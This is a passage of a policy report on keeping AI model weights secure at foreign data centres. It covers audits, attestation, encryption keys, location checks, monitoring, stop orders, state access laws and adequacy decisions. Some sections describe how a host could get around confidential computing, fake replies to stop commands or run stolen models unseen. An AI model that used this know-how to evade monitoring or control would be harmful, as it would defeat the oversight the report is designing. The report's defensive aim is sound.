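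The investigation took more than four years, and the Commission continued to use the software for most of that time. Wiewiórowski accepted that the remaining transfers to countries without an adequacy decision could rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest, because they were limited, exceptional and occasional. An AI developer would struggle to use the same exception, because a model that serves users from a foreign data centre stays there continuously.

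Critics also doubted how much the new terms could achieve against the American government. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025) pointed out that the closure came only weeks after a Microsoft executive testified under oath in France that he could not guarantee American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without France's permission.

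The EDPS relied on documentation from the Commission and Microsoft to conclude that the transfers were limited. Neither the contract nor the EDPS's own order gave it an independent view of the data leaving Microsoft's systems.

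## Checking a data centre from a distance

The EDPS relied on documents alone in the Microsoft case, but a developer that rents a data centre can also get evidence that the host's staff have no part in producing. The table lists the kinds of evidence in order, from those that require the most trust in the host to those that require the least.

| Evidence | Who examines what | How often | What it can establish | What it misses |
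|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and warranties | The host describes its own controls | Before signing, then perhaps yearly | What the host has promised | Whatever the host hides or does not know |
| Certificates and audit reports | An auditor paid by the host checks documents and samples | Usually yearly | That certain controls existed and mostly worked | Sites and subcontractors outside the audit |
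| The developer's inspections and tests | The developer's staff or contractors examine the site and try to break in | A few days a year | The state of the site on those days | Changes between visits |
| Continuous logs | The developer's software reads records of access and activity | Constantly | What the machines recorded | Events that left no record |
| Control of encryption keys | The developer's key server decides which machines may read the weights | Whenever a machine starts | That a stolen drive is useless | What happens after the key is released |
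| Attestation | The chip reports its own state and the developer checks its signature | At start-up, sometimes repeated | That a genuine chip started approved software | Physical attacks and flaws in the approved software |
| Location checks | Distant servers time the chip's replies | As often as the developer likes | How far away the chip can be | What people at the site are doing |

### Questionnaires and certificates

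In a security questionnaire, the host states who can enter its server rooms, how it screens contractors and how quickly it reports a break-in. The developer then writes the important answers into the contract as warranties, which entitle it to compensation if they prove false. This costs little, and a false answer gives the developer a reason to leave. But the answers depend on the person who filled in the form, who may be honest but mistaken. TikTok, for instance, was wrong for years about where it stored some of its data.

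The outside checks that cloud companies most often show their customers are certification to ISO 27001, an international standard, and SOC 2, an American type of audit report. For ISO 27001, a certification body checks that the host has a working system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls for them and continually reviewing both. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The host chooses which sites and services it covers, so it may not include the building that holds the developer's weights.

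A customer usually learns more from a SOC 2 report, which is issued by an accounting firm. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests samples of records covering several months, for example to see whether the host cancelled the access cards of staff who had left, and lists the cases where a control failed. Either type may leave out the controls of subcontractors, which at a data centre can include the guards or the owner of the building.

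The host pays for both audits, and neither specifically tests whether the site could protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres. Hosts may also advertise a tier rating from 1 to 4, in a system run by an American telecommunications association. The rating takes physical security into account, but it mainly measures how well a site keeps running when something breaks. A Tier 4 rating is therefore good evidence that a site should survive a power cut, but little evidence about who could copy a drive there.

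A developer with enough bargaining power can require the host's auditor to check what happens to replaced drives and which subcontractors enter the building, and to send the results directly to the developer.

### What Microsoft's auditors and customers missed

Microsoft's cloud services held ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports during two well-documented failures.

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email that 22 organisations kept in Microsoft's cloud, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine, and they forged logins with it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. But after an outage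 it had stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no automatic system to alert staff to old keys that were still valid. When the board published its findings, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had set up on detailed mailbox logs. At the time, Microsoft provided those logs only to customers with a more expensive licence, so other customers were much less likely to notice an intrusion.

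The same thing could happen to an AI host's tenants. If the host's staff have lost track of an old key, they will not mention it when they answer a questionnaire, and an auditor who samples a few keys may see only the new ones. The most useful protection a tenant can negotiate is the right to receive detailed logs and check them itself.

The second failure came to light in July 2025, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had for years helped maintain cloud systems that Microsoft ran for the US Defense Department. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them, but many lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, and within days of the article it stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica reported no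 case in which an engineer had abused the arrangement.

An auditor who asked whether cleared Americans supervised the foreign engineers would have been told, truthfully, that they did. The auditor also needed to ask whether the supervisors understood the commands they were typing. A developer that asks a host for a list of people with access should therefore ask who writes the commands as well as who enters them.

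Both failures happened at one company, Microsoft, so they do not show how often certified providers fail. But Microsoft can spend far more on security than most data centre operators, and few customers have more reason to check their providers than the Defense Department does.

### Visits and break-in tests

The developer can also send its own staff to compare serial numbers with the inventory, follow a broken drive from the server to the shredder, and check who has been in the server room. It can hire specialists to try to break into the building or its network. All of this requires the host's consent, even though the Code of Practice calls for regular inspections.

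Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of checking or controlling AI chips and put physical inspection among those that could be used now. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips and install security cameras to watch them between visits. They were writing about treaties between states, whose inspectors would have diplomatic backing, but a tenant could require the same cameras in its lease. The cameras would still depend on the host's electricity and probably on its network, so a gap in the video might result from either a power cut or a cover-up.

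Inspectors are good at finding carelessness, such as a propped-open door or an unlocked cage. They are much less likely to find a server component that someone has tampered with unless they take machines apart.

### Logs and encryption keys

In a rented data centre, the host's systems record who opened which door and which administrator changed which machine, while the developer's software records what happened on the servers it runs. The developer's own logs will not show that a technician was in the server room at 3 a.m., so to find out, the developer has to rely on the host's logs and trust the host to keep them honestly.

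Copying each log entry off site immediately makes later tampering harder. The developer can also include in each entry a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes at all. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Neither method can reveal an event that the machine never recorded.

Encrypting model weights protects them and also lets the developer track which machines request access to them. Suppose the developer stores its weights abroad in encrypted form and keeps the key on a server in its own country. Each machine that needs the weights has to request the key, so the developer gets a record of every request that the host cannot edit, showing which machine made it and when. If the developer has rented 500 servers, a request from a 501st means something is wrong.

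A machine must decrypt the model weights to use them, so the key server has to check the machine's software before sending it the key. If the server checks only the machine's name, a host that has altered the software will receive the weights in readable form.

### Attestation, step by step

Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that several parties could read a model's weights on an ordinary server, including the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, and anyone with physical access. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data inside a hardware-protected area. It encrypts the data in memory and on the connections between chips.

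A dishonest host could falsely claim to have switched this protection on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the version built into AMD's processors, lists other possible deceptions, such as changing the customer's code before loading it or running a different program that imitates the real one. Customers can guard against these deceptions with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its hardware and software. A distant party can then check the statement. On a server with Nvidia's AI chips, attestation works roughly as follows.

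1. **Manufacture.** Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip. Software cannot read it, and neither can the host.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads. Changing a single character of that software changes the result. The AI chip also mixes its built-in secret with measurements of its own firmware to produce the key that signs its reports, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.
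3. **Signature.** The developer sends the machine a new random number. The machine puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot reuse an old report from before it altered the software.
4. **Remote check.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and makes sure that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with a list of known good values. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, supplies its own signed measurements, and Nvidia's checking service can examine both sets together.
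5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the developer's key server sends the key that decrypts the weights. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), a design for hosts that the customer does not trust, the key works only on the particular protected machine that passed the check.

Suppose a technician at a foreign data centre installs an altered operating system that copies everything in memory to another computer. When the machine next starts, the measurement is different and the check fails. The key stays in the developer's own country, so the technician has only a disk of encrypted data. The developer also has a dated record of the failure, which it can raise with the host.

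NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it may not reveal an attack on a server that has been running for weeks. The design for untrusted hosts repeats attestation about every 72 minutes, which still leaves enough time between checks to copy a great deal of data.

A successful check also does not mean that the approved software is free of flaws. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the manufacturer's attestation system. The developer therefore relies less on the host and more on Nvidia, Intel or AMD. This is better for most developers, since they use those companies' chips anyway.

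For a regulator, signed reports have an advantage over every other document in the developer's file, because an official in Brussels could check the signatures without taking the word of the developer or the host.

### What current chips can do, and what it costs

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, which would rule it out for large models. Nvidia's product information now describes protection for up to eight Blackwell chips working together and, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, for a whole rack of 72 chips from the newer Rubin generation.

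Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for developers who run advanced models on other companies' servers. On a bare-metal server, none of the host's software runs underneath the tenant's. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Nebius are among the cloud companies that support Nvidia's confidential computing, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the capacity Nebius plans to rent in Saudi Arabia will have the feature. Lambda, an American cloud company, also advertises that tenants of its bare-metal servers can carry out their own attestation using the servers' security chip.

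Other manufacturers' chips may lack the feature. According to the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips did not yet support it. The post also notes that Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in.

The cost is some loss of speed, and estimates vary widely.

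| Test | Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Answering requests | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering requests at a fixed rate | 15% and 17.5%, for two models |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra | Answering requests with a large model | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200 | Answering requests, tuned software | About 1–3% |
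| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200 | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | About 10–13% |

The first row comes from Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), *Confidential LLM Inference*, and the second from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a test by Mozilla staff. The table gives the lost speed as a percentage of the original speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed instead, which gives higher figures of 17.7 and 21.1 percent.

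Software explains much of the variation. The chips calculate as fast as before, but encrypting the data sent between them takes time, and standard software often makes the chips wait for it. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they all had a reason to tune their systems well. A developer that switches on the protection without similar tuning could lose a third of its capacity.

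The loss of performance is least certain for training across many servers. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks the direct route between an AI chip and the network, so data going to another server must pass through the main processor. They did not measure the effect. Large training runs constantly move data between thousands of chips, so they could lose more than the 10 to 13 percent measured on a single server. Confidential computing is therefore easier to require for finished models that answer users' requests than for training.

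### When the host is the suspect

In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current confidential computing hardware. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

Confidential computing still helps against hackers working over the internet, other tenants on a shared machine, and host employees who can only log in remotely. It is much weaker against a host that wants to steal from its tenant, because the host owns the building and its technicians can work on the machines undisturbed. A successful attack could also undermine attestation, so that the developer receives a valid signature from a machine that is no longer secure.

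Scher and Thiergart cautioned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Ansari similarly wrote in 2026 that the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical access was substantial but narrowing.

A rule that accepted attestation as sufficient proof would be reasonable for a site where the developer is mainly worried about other tenants. If the host has close ties to its government, the developer would also need evidence of who has physical access to the machines. The developer could post its own guards at the server room, seal the server cases, and inspect the seals at irregular intervals. A tenant with only a few racks could not afford this, and might have to keep its most valuable models elsewhere.

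*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the protection into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can verify claims about how the chip is used. Trying to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. The design is meant to resist even attacks by states, but nobody has built it yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

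### Finding out where the chips are

Customers of a cloud company may not know which building they are using, for example when one host rents capacity from another. Timing a chip's reply gives a partial check on its location. The speed of light limits a signal to 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go to the chip and back, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

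Suppose a host claims that a developer's weights are near Amsterdam when they are at Neom in Saudi Arabia, more than 3,000 kilometres away. A server in Amsterdam would wait at least 20 milliseconds for a reply from Neom. The host can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it cannot send one faster than light, so the check is better at exposing a distant chip than at pinpointing a near one. The area within 300 kilometres of Abu Dhabi includes parts of Iran and Oman, so the developer would need several servers in different places to narrow down a chip's location there.

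The chip has to sign its replies with a private key, or a different machine in Amsterdam could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of that key as the main danger, since a thief could use it to reply from anywhere. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, a small fraction of the cost of a data centre.

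On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia is requiring it for audits by the US export control agency, which wants to know whether anyone has smuggled the chips elsewhere. Developers that rent the chips could ask their hosts to share the results, although they are not the software's intended users.

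Even a precise location would not show who can log in to the machine from another country, which was the main problem in the TikTok case.

### Monitoring, complete logs and stop orders

The checks so far mostly concern theft. A developer also needs to know that its oversight of the model works at the rented site.

Attestation can show that a monitoring program started. The developer includes the program in the approved software, so a machine without it has the wrong measurement and never gets the key. To check that the program is still running, the developer can have it send signed messages every few seconds and treat a missing message as an alarm. The developer has to do this itself because the host cannot see inside the protected area and so cannot monitor the model. Confidential mode also disables some of the developer's own tools. Asad and Grunseid found that it turns off detailed activity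 tracing on the AI chips, because the traces could leak protected data.

It is harder to establish whether the logs are complete. One approach is to compare them with records from other sources. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power use for billing. If the bill shows 10,000 chip-hours and the developer's logs account for only 9,000, somebody may have run an unlogged job. Software can also recognise AI training from such data. In one set of tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

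These comparisons can reveal an intruder or a careless host, but a dishonest host could alter the bill and its own records so that they agree. It could also run a stolen model on machines the developer doesn't know about, which checking the rented machines would not uncover.

Stopping a job raises the same difficulty, because a host that had taken control of the machines could fake their reply to a stop command. It would be safer for the software inside the protected area to require a new signed authorisation every hour and erase the weights from memory if none arrived. Cutting the network connection would then stop the model instead of keeping it running. But an ordinary network failure could also halt an expensive training run, so developers would be tempted to allow long gaps between authorisations.

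Researchers have proposed building off-switches into the chips. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits on each chip would stop working unless they received a new digital licence. In another, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. Ansari says such off-switches need more research, and notes that many states would object to anyone else being able to disable their chips.

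Until such chips exist, a developer can run drills with its own staff in the server room. Colleagues in its home country order a job to stop, and the staff on site check whether the machines go idle and power consumption falls. A drill tests the equipment and the host's procedures, but it cannot show whether the host would cooperate in a real dispute.

### Outside audits of AI developers

A developer that does all these checks still produces the record of them itself. In 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine developers at four levels of assurance. At the highest level, as Ansari summarises it, auditors would inspect physical facilities at short notice, verify the hardware, take sample chips apart and monitor continuously for signs of deception. A regulator would learn the most about a foreign host from audits at this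 level, but Brundage and colleagues consider them not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

Less demanding audits could still examine the developer's paperwork about a host, such as its inspection reports, attestation records and list of sites. This would catch a developer that had never asked the host about its safety controls, but it would not detect false answers from the host.

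Lee's report instead addresses data centre operators, and recommends technical measures, company policies and government incentives covering six layers of security, from the chips to the geopolitical situation of the site. An operator that followed this advice would be safer, but an American or European government has little besides access to chips to offer a Gulf operator or withhold from it.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which do not depend on the host's machines. People who work at a data centre know things that logs don't record, such as which contractor never shows a badge. ProPublica's account of the digital escorts relied on people who had worked in the programme. A developer could ask for the right to interview the host's staff in private and to give them a confidential way to report problems. Employees in a country with harsh secrecy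 laws would take a real risk in using it.

Any auditor the developer appoints will need the host's permission to enter the building. A hosting contract could grant this permission by copying the audit terms in the EU's standard contractual clauses.

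## What the host state can do, and who can judge it

A hosting contract can let the developer's auditors into the site, but the host country's government is not a party to it. That government can order the provider to hand over data secretly, and it can seize or close the site. It may also be unable to protect the site from attack.

### Orders and secrecy

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. If an intelligence agency asked a Chinese data centre operator for a tenant's model weights, the operator could break the law by warning the tenant. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends in practice, partly because little is public about how the agencies use it.

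A cloud provider can be subject to orders from governments other than the one where its servers are located. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data it controls, even if the data is abroad. A developer that rents servers in Frankfurt from an American company therefore has to assess both the German and American governments. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not rule out American access to French data, though he said it had never happened. European regulators do not treat the absence of past access as decisive.

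EU law gives a host in Europe some grounds to resist foreign orders for data. Under EDPB guidelines from June 2025, a foreign authority's order has no automatic force in the EU without an international agreement, and a company needs its own legal basis under the GDPR before it discloses personal data, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European law, and model weights could count as such data. An American host might then have to break either American or European law, and the developer would have no say in which.

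### Seizure and closure

In January 2012 American authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload, which they accused of mass copyright infringement, and searched the servers it rented in Virginia. A customer in Ohio who filmed high school sports had stored his business's videos there. He had done nothing wrong, but he lost access to them and spent years asking a court to return them. A developer in a shared data center could similarly lose its machines because of an investigation into another tenant or the host.

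Friendly governments also take control of companies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared losing the company's technology and production. It suspended the order about seven weeks later. A developer that looked only for authoritarian host states would have missed this risk.

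If the host state closes a site, it interrupts the developer's business, but seizing the site can also expose the model weights if the machines are still running when officials arrive. Software that erases the weights unless the developer keeps renewing its authorisation would help protect them, provided officials have not already tampered with the hardware.

### Attack

Iran's strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map that purported to show the site. People familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had also been attacked. The site's location had not been public until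 then.

Emirati officials responded by reworking the plan for the whole campus. Besides spreading the later phases over several sites, they are considering interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Some buildings may go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan.

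These changes would make the developer's checks harder. It would have to inspect guards, technicians and server rooms at several sites. A host preparing for missile attacks also has reason to keep spare copies of its tenants' data elsewhere, so a developer has to know where its weights would go in an emergency as well as where they are now.

A developer could have predicted some of this by asking how close the site was to a military base, but it could not have known when a war would start. The strikes came from a third government, over which neither the host nor the host state had any authority.

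### Whether a company can judge a government

EU data law assumes that a company can assess a foreign legal system. A company does have some advantages, since it knows what it is sending and who handles it, and it can hire local lawyers. But it cannot see secret orders, which the law may forbid the cloud provider to disclose.

The developer also has reasons to reach a favourable conclusion, especially if the host state is its customer or investor. An outside legal opinion only partly solves this, because the developer chooses the lawyer and the question.

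Governments have their own biases, but unlike companies, they can use intelligence services to learn what another state does in secret, and they can bargain for changes to its rules. After the CJEU struck down the second EU-US data deal in 2020, the Commission negotiated with Washington for two years. President Biden then issued Executive Order 14086, which put new limits on American surveillance and created a way for Europeans to complain about it.

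### How an adequacy decision works

In an adequacy decision, the European Commission judges a country's data protection so that individual exporters do not have to. Article 45 of the GDPR requires it to examine the rule of law and respect for human rights, the laws on security and on public authorities' access to data, whether people have enforceable rights, whether there is an effective independent regulator, and the country's international commitments.

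The Commission publishes a draft, the EDPB gives an opinion, and a committee of member state representatives must approve the text. For Brazil, this last stage took less than five months. The Commission published its draft in September 2025, the EDPB gave its opinion in November, and the EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection on 27 January 2026.

The Commission must then monitor the country, review the decision at least every four years, and repeal, amend or suspend it if protection is no longer adequate. Some decisions also expire automatically. The Commission renewed its decisions on the United Kingdom in December 2025, and they run until 27 December 2031 unless it extends them.

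Unlike the Brazilian and British decisions, the American one covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework and promise to follow its rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces those promises. A similar arrangement for data centres would combine a judgement about the host state with a list of companies that had accepted specific obligations.

### Three decisions on the United States

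| Scheme | Commission decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | The CJEU struck it down in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | The CJEU struck it down in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | In force; an appeal is pending |

US intelligence agencies' access to European data was the main reason for both annulments. The Commission adopted the third decision against the European Parliament's non-binding advice, according to legal scholar Max Noll's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

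Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the CJEU on 31 October. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists his four grounds. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, the body that hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges do not make it independent, and that a tribunal needs a basis in law, whereas the executive created this one. His other grounds are that American agencies can collect data in bulk without an independent body's prior approval, and that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so.

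The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, which have since changed. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. European law requires data protection authorities to be independent of government. The Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers*. Noyb asked the Commission to withdraw the decision and announced a lawsuit of its own, which it expects to take two to three years.

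Lawyers disagree about how much damage the ruling does. Noll thinks it removes a precondition for adequacy. He says the president could restore the FTC's independence in data protection matters by executive order, but considers this unlikely. noyb argues that the Review Court's independence rests on an order the president can change at any time. IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* argues that the ruling does not bring down the complaints system along with the FTC's independence, and Noll agrees that the Supreme Court's reasoning does not extend to limits the executive places on itself. But he notes that President Trump has already removed the Democratic members of intelligence oversight bodies, who say their removal violated the executive order.

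*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November that the American official who runs the framework and a senior Commission official both saw no threat to its validity. They are responsible for the framework, so their confidence is weak evidence of how judges will rule. Earlier stages of the case may not help much in predicting the ruling either. In a Cross-Border Data Forum discussion, the privacy researcher Joe Jones pointed out that the CJEU usually follows its advocate general's preliminary opinion, but has sometimes done the opposite in data transfer cases.

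An appeal to the CJEU is limited to points of law, so the judges could rule on Latombe's objections without deciding whether the framework still works after *Slaughter*. A later case could then reopen the question.

### What exporters gain and what they risk

An adequacy decision replaces thousands of separate assessments with one. If a decision had been in force, the Swedish companies that each had to defend the same Google tool would not have had to study American surveillance law. Exporters that use the standard contract also benefit. After the *Latombe* judgment, the American law firm Skadden (2025) advised them to cite the court's endorsement in their own transfer assessments. It also told companies that rely on the framework to keep the standard contract ready in case a court annuls the decision.

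The Commission's decision can keep transfers lawful after the facts behind it have changed. Even if noyb is right that *Slaughter* destroyed the framework's foundations, transfers under it remain lawful until the Commission repeals the decision or the CJEU annuls it. By noyb's account, companies that made their own assessments have to update them immediately and should conclude that their transfers are unlawful. The verification duty therefore reacts faster than the state-level finding to a change in the host state, at least on paper.

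A court can annul a finding with immediate effect. When the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020, it gave the more than 5,000 participating companies no transition period. Many could sign the standard contract instead and keep sending data while they worked out whether it was enough. AI developers would have no stopgap if a court annulled a finding about a country where they had built a large training cluster, because they would need to find chips and electricity elsewhere. A finding about host states would therefore need an expiry date or a transition period. The EU's decisions on Britain, which run for a fixed term, are a better model than its decisions on the United States.

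Political pressure is harder to remove. Noyb blames industry lobbying for the Commission's repeated approvals of the United States, and Noll describes a strong political interest in easy data transfers. Regardless of those accounts, an EU body that declares the home country of the EU's largest technology suppliers unsafe has to expect consequences beyond data protection.

### Assurances in exchange for chips

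For AI data centres in the Gulf, the nearest equivalent to an adequacy decision is an export deal. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In May 2025, the UAE and US governments also promised to control who could use the Abu Dhabi campus, including by checking customers' identities.

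In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi firm Humain. It said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not specify them. A developer could therefore know that its host had passed an American security review but not whether the review had covered staff screening, encryption keys or the handling of broken drives.

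Microsoft's arrangement with G42 is older and involves a developer directly. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, prepared with the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to meet standards for security and the responsible use of AI. The companies described these commitments in general terms and did not release the text. The following month, Smith said Microsoft was still considering how to protect model weights at G42's sites, and that one option was a physically separate area with restricted access.

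Despite its name, the agreement is between companies. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and can sue if G42 breaks its promises, but neither helps much if the Emirati government gives G42 an order.

The export bargains also address a different danger from the one EU law addresses. Washington mainly wants to keep chips and computing power away from China, so the UAE's promises concern third parties. For an adequacy decision, the European Commission would assess what the UAE's own agencies may do with data on its territory and whether anyone can complain. American officials may have asked these questions in private, but there is no published answer that a court could review or a developer could cite in its file.

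The bargain is also weaker evidence because the United States judges whether the UAE is a safe place for American technology while the UAE pays for data centres in the United States. The Commission has trade interests in its adequacy decisions, but it has to publish its reasoning, and Latombe could take it to court.

### Keeping the data centres at home

A government could also stop its companies from hosting models abroad at all. On 14 September 2026 President Trump criticised Google's plan for a large data centre project in Finland. He was "not happy" with it and wanted the company to change its mind, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). The next day Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told AFP that the investment would be good for Finland's relations with the US, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi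 Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026).

Trump went further at a White House news conference on 20 November. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries, then immediately adding that they could, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He also promised "tremendous penalties" and said the Finnish project would not go ahead. He said this was because China would otherwise "take all of them", and argued that the jobs should stay in the United States.

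Headlines that described a ban therefore went beyond Trump's words, which threatened heavy taxes. He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his own officials. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, found no details on enforcement either. By early December there was no sign of an executive order, bill or tax rule to carry out the threat. A new tax would normally have to pass Congress, which his opponents had just won control of. He could act sooner through chip export licences, which the Commerce Department already uses to decide what foreign data centres can buy.

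It is also unclear what counts as building abroad. Google clearly builds in Finland, but an American developer that rents machines from a Dutch or Emirati host builds nothing, although its weights are just as exposed. Trump did not say whether the tax would apply to the American partners in the Abu Dhabi campus he helped unveil in 2025, which an Emirati company leads.

### Arguments for and against hosting abroad

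Supporters of foreign data centres mostly cite competition with China. The Lexington Institute's *Next Stop in the President's AI Buildout*, published in 2025 by a Virginia think tank, recommends letting American companies use their best chips in data centres they build in friendly or neutral countries. It says the companies would in effect be shipping chips to themselves, and that a refusal would push other countries towards Chinese chips. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry when he said that China would take the data centres. He did not explain whether he meant that China would steal the technology or win the business, and keeping American companies at home would make the second more likely.

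Ten days after the news conference, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argued for global partnerships and for an effort to rebuild Americans' trust in AI. Much of the case for partnerships rests on local opposition, since data centres that American communities refuse will have to go somewhere. A bill that the Senate passed on 19 November would weaken that case somewhat by speeding up permits for power plants and transmission lines, although it would not oblige any town to accept a data centre.

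The main security argument against hosting abroad is that it exposes valuable models to other governments and other countries' wars. Brookings warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival, and strikes have already hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. According to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026), Trump also believes that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands. Hosting at home would serve that aim, but it would not protect the models from remote hackers.

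None of these arguments applies equally everywhere. Finland belongs to the EU and NATO and has independent courts and a data protection authority. The UAE has a cloud host controlled by its national security adviser, and the country has recently been under missile attack. The case for keeping a model out of the UAE is much stronger if the model is unreleased, because its theft could not be undone, than if it is older and resembles one that anyone can download. A flat tax on foreign construction would ignore these differences between countries and between models, and a company could avoid it by renting from the riskier host instead of building in the safer country.

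Keeping American models in the United States would also do little for European regulators, because hosts there are subject to the CLOUD Act and Section 702.

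## The EU assessment applied to model weights

Developers will probably keep renting from foreign hosts, and no law yet sets out how to assess one. The EDPB's six steps for personal data offer a starting point. The case below, which uses invented names and figures, applies them to an AI model.

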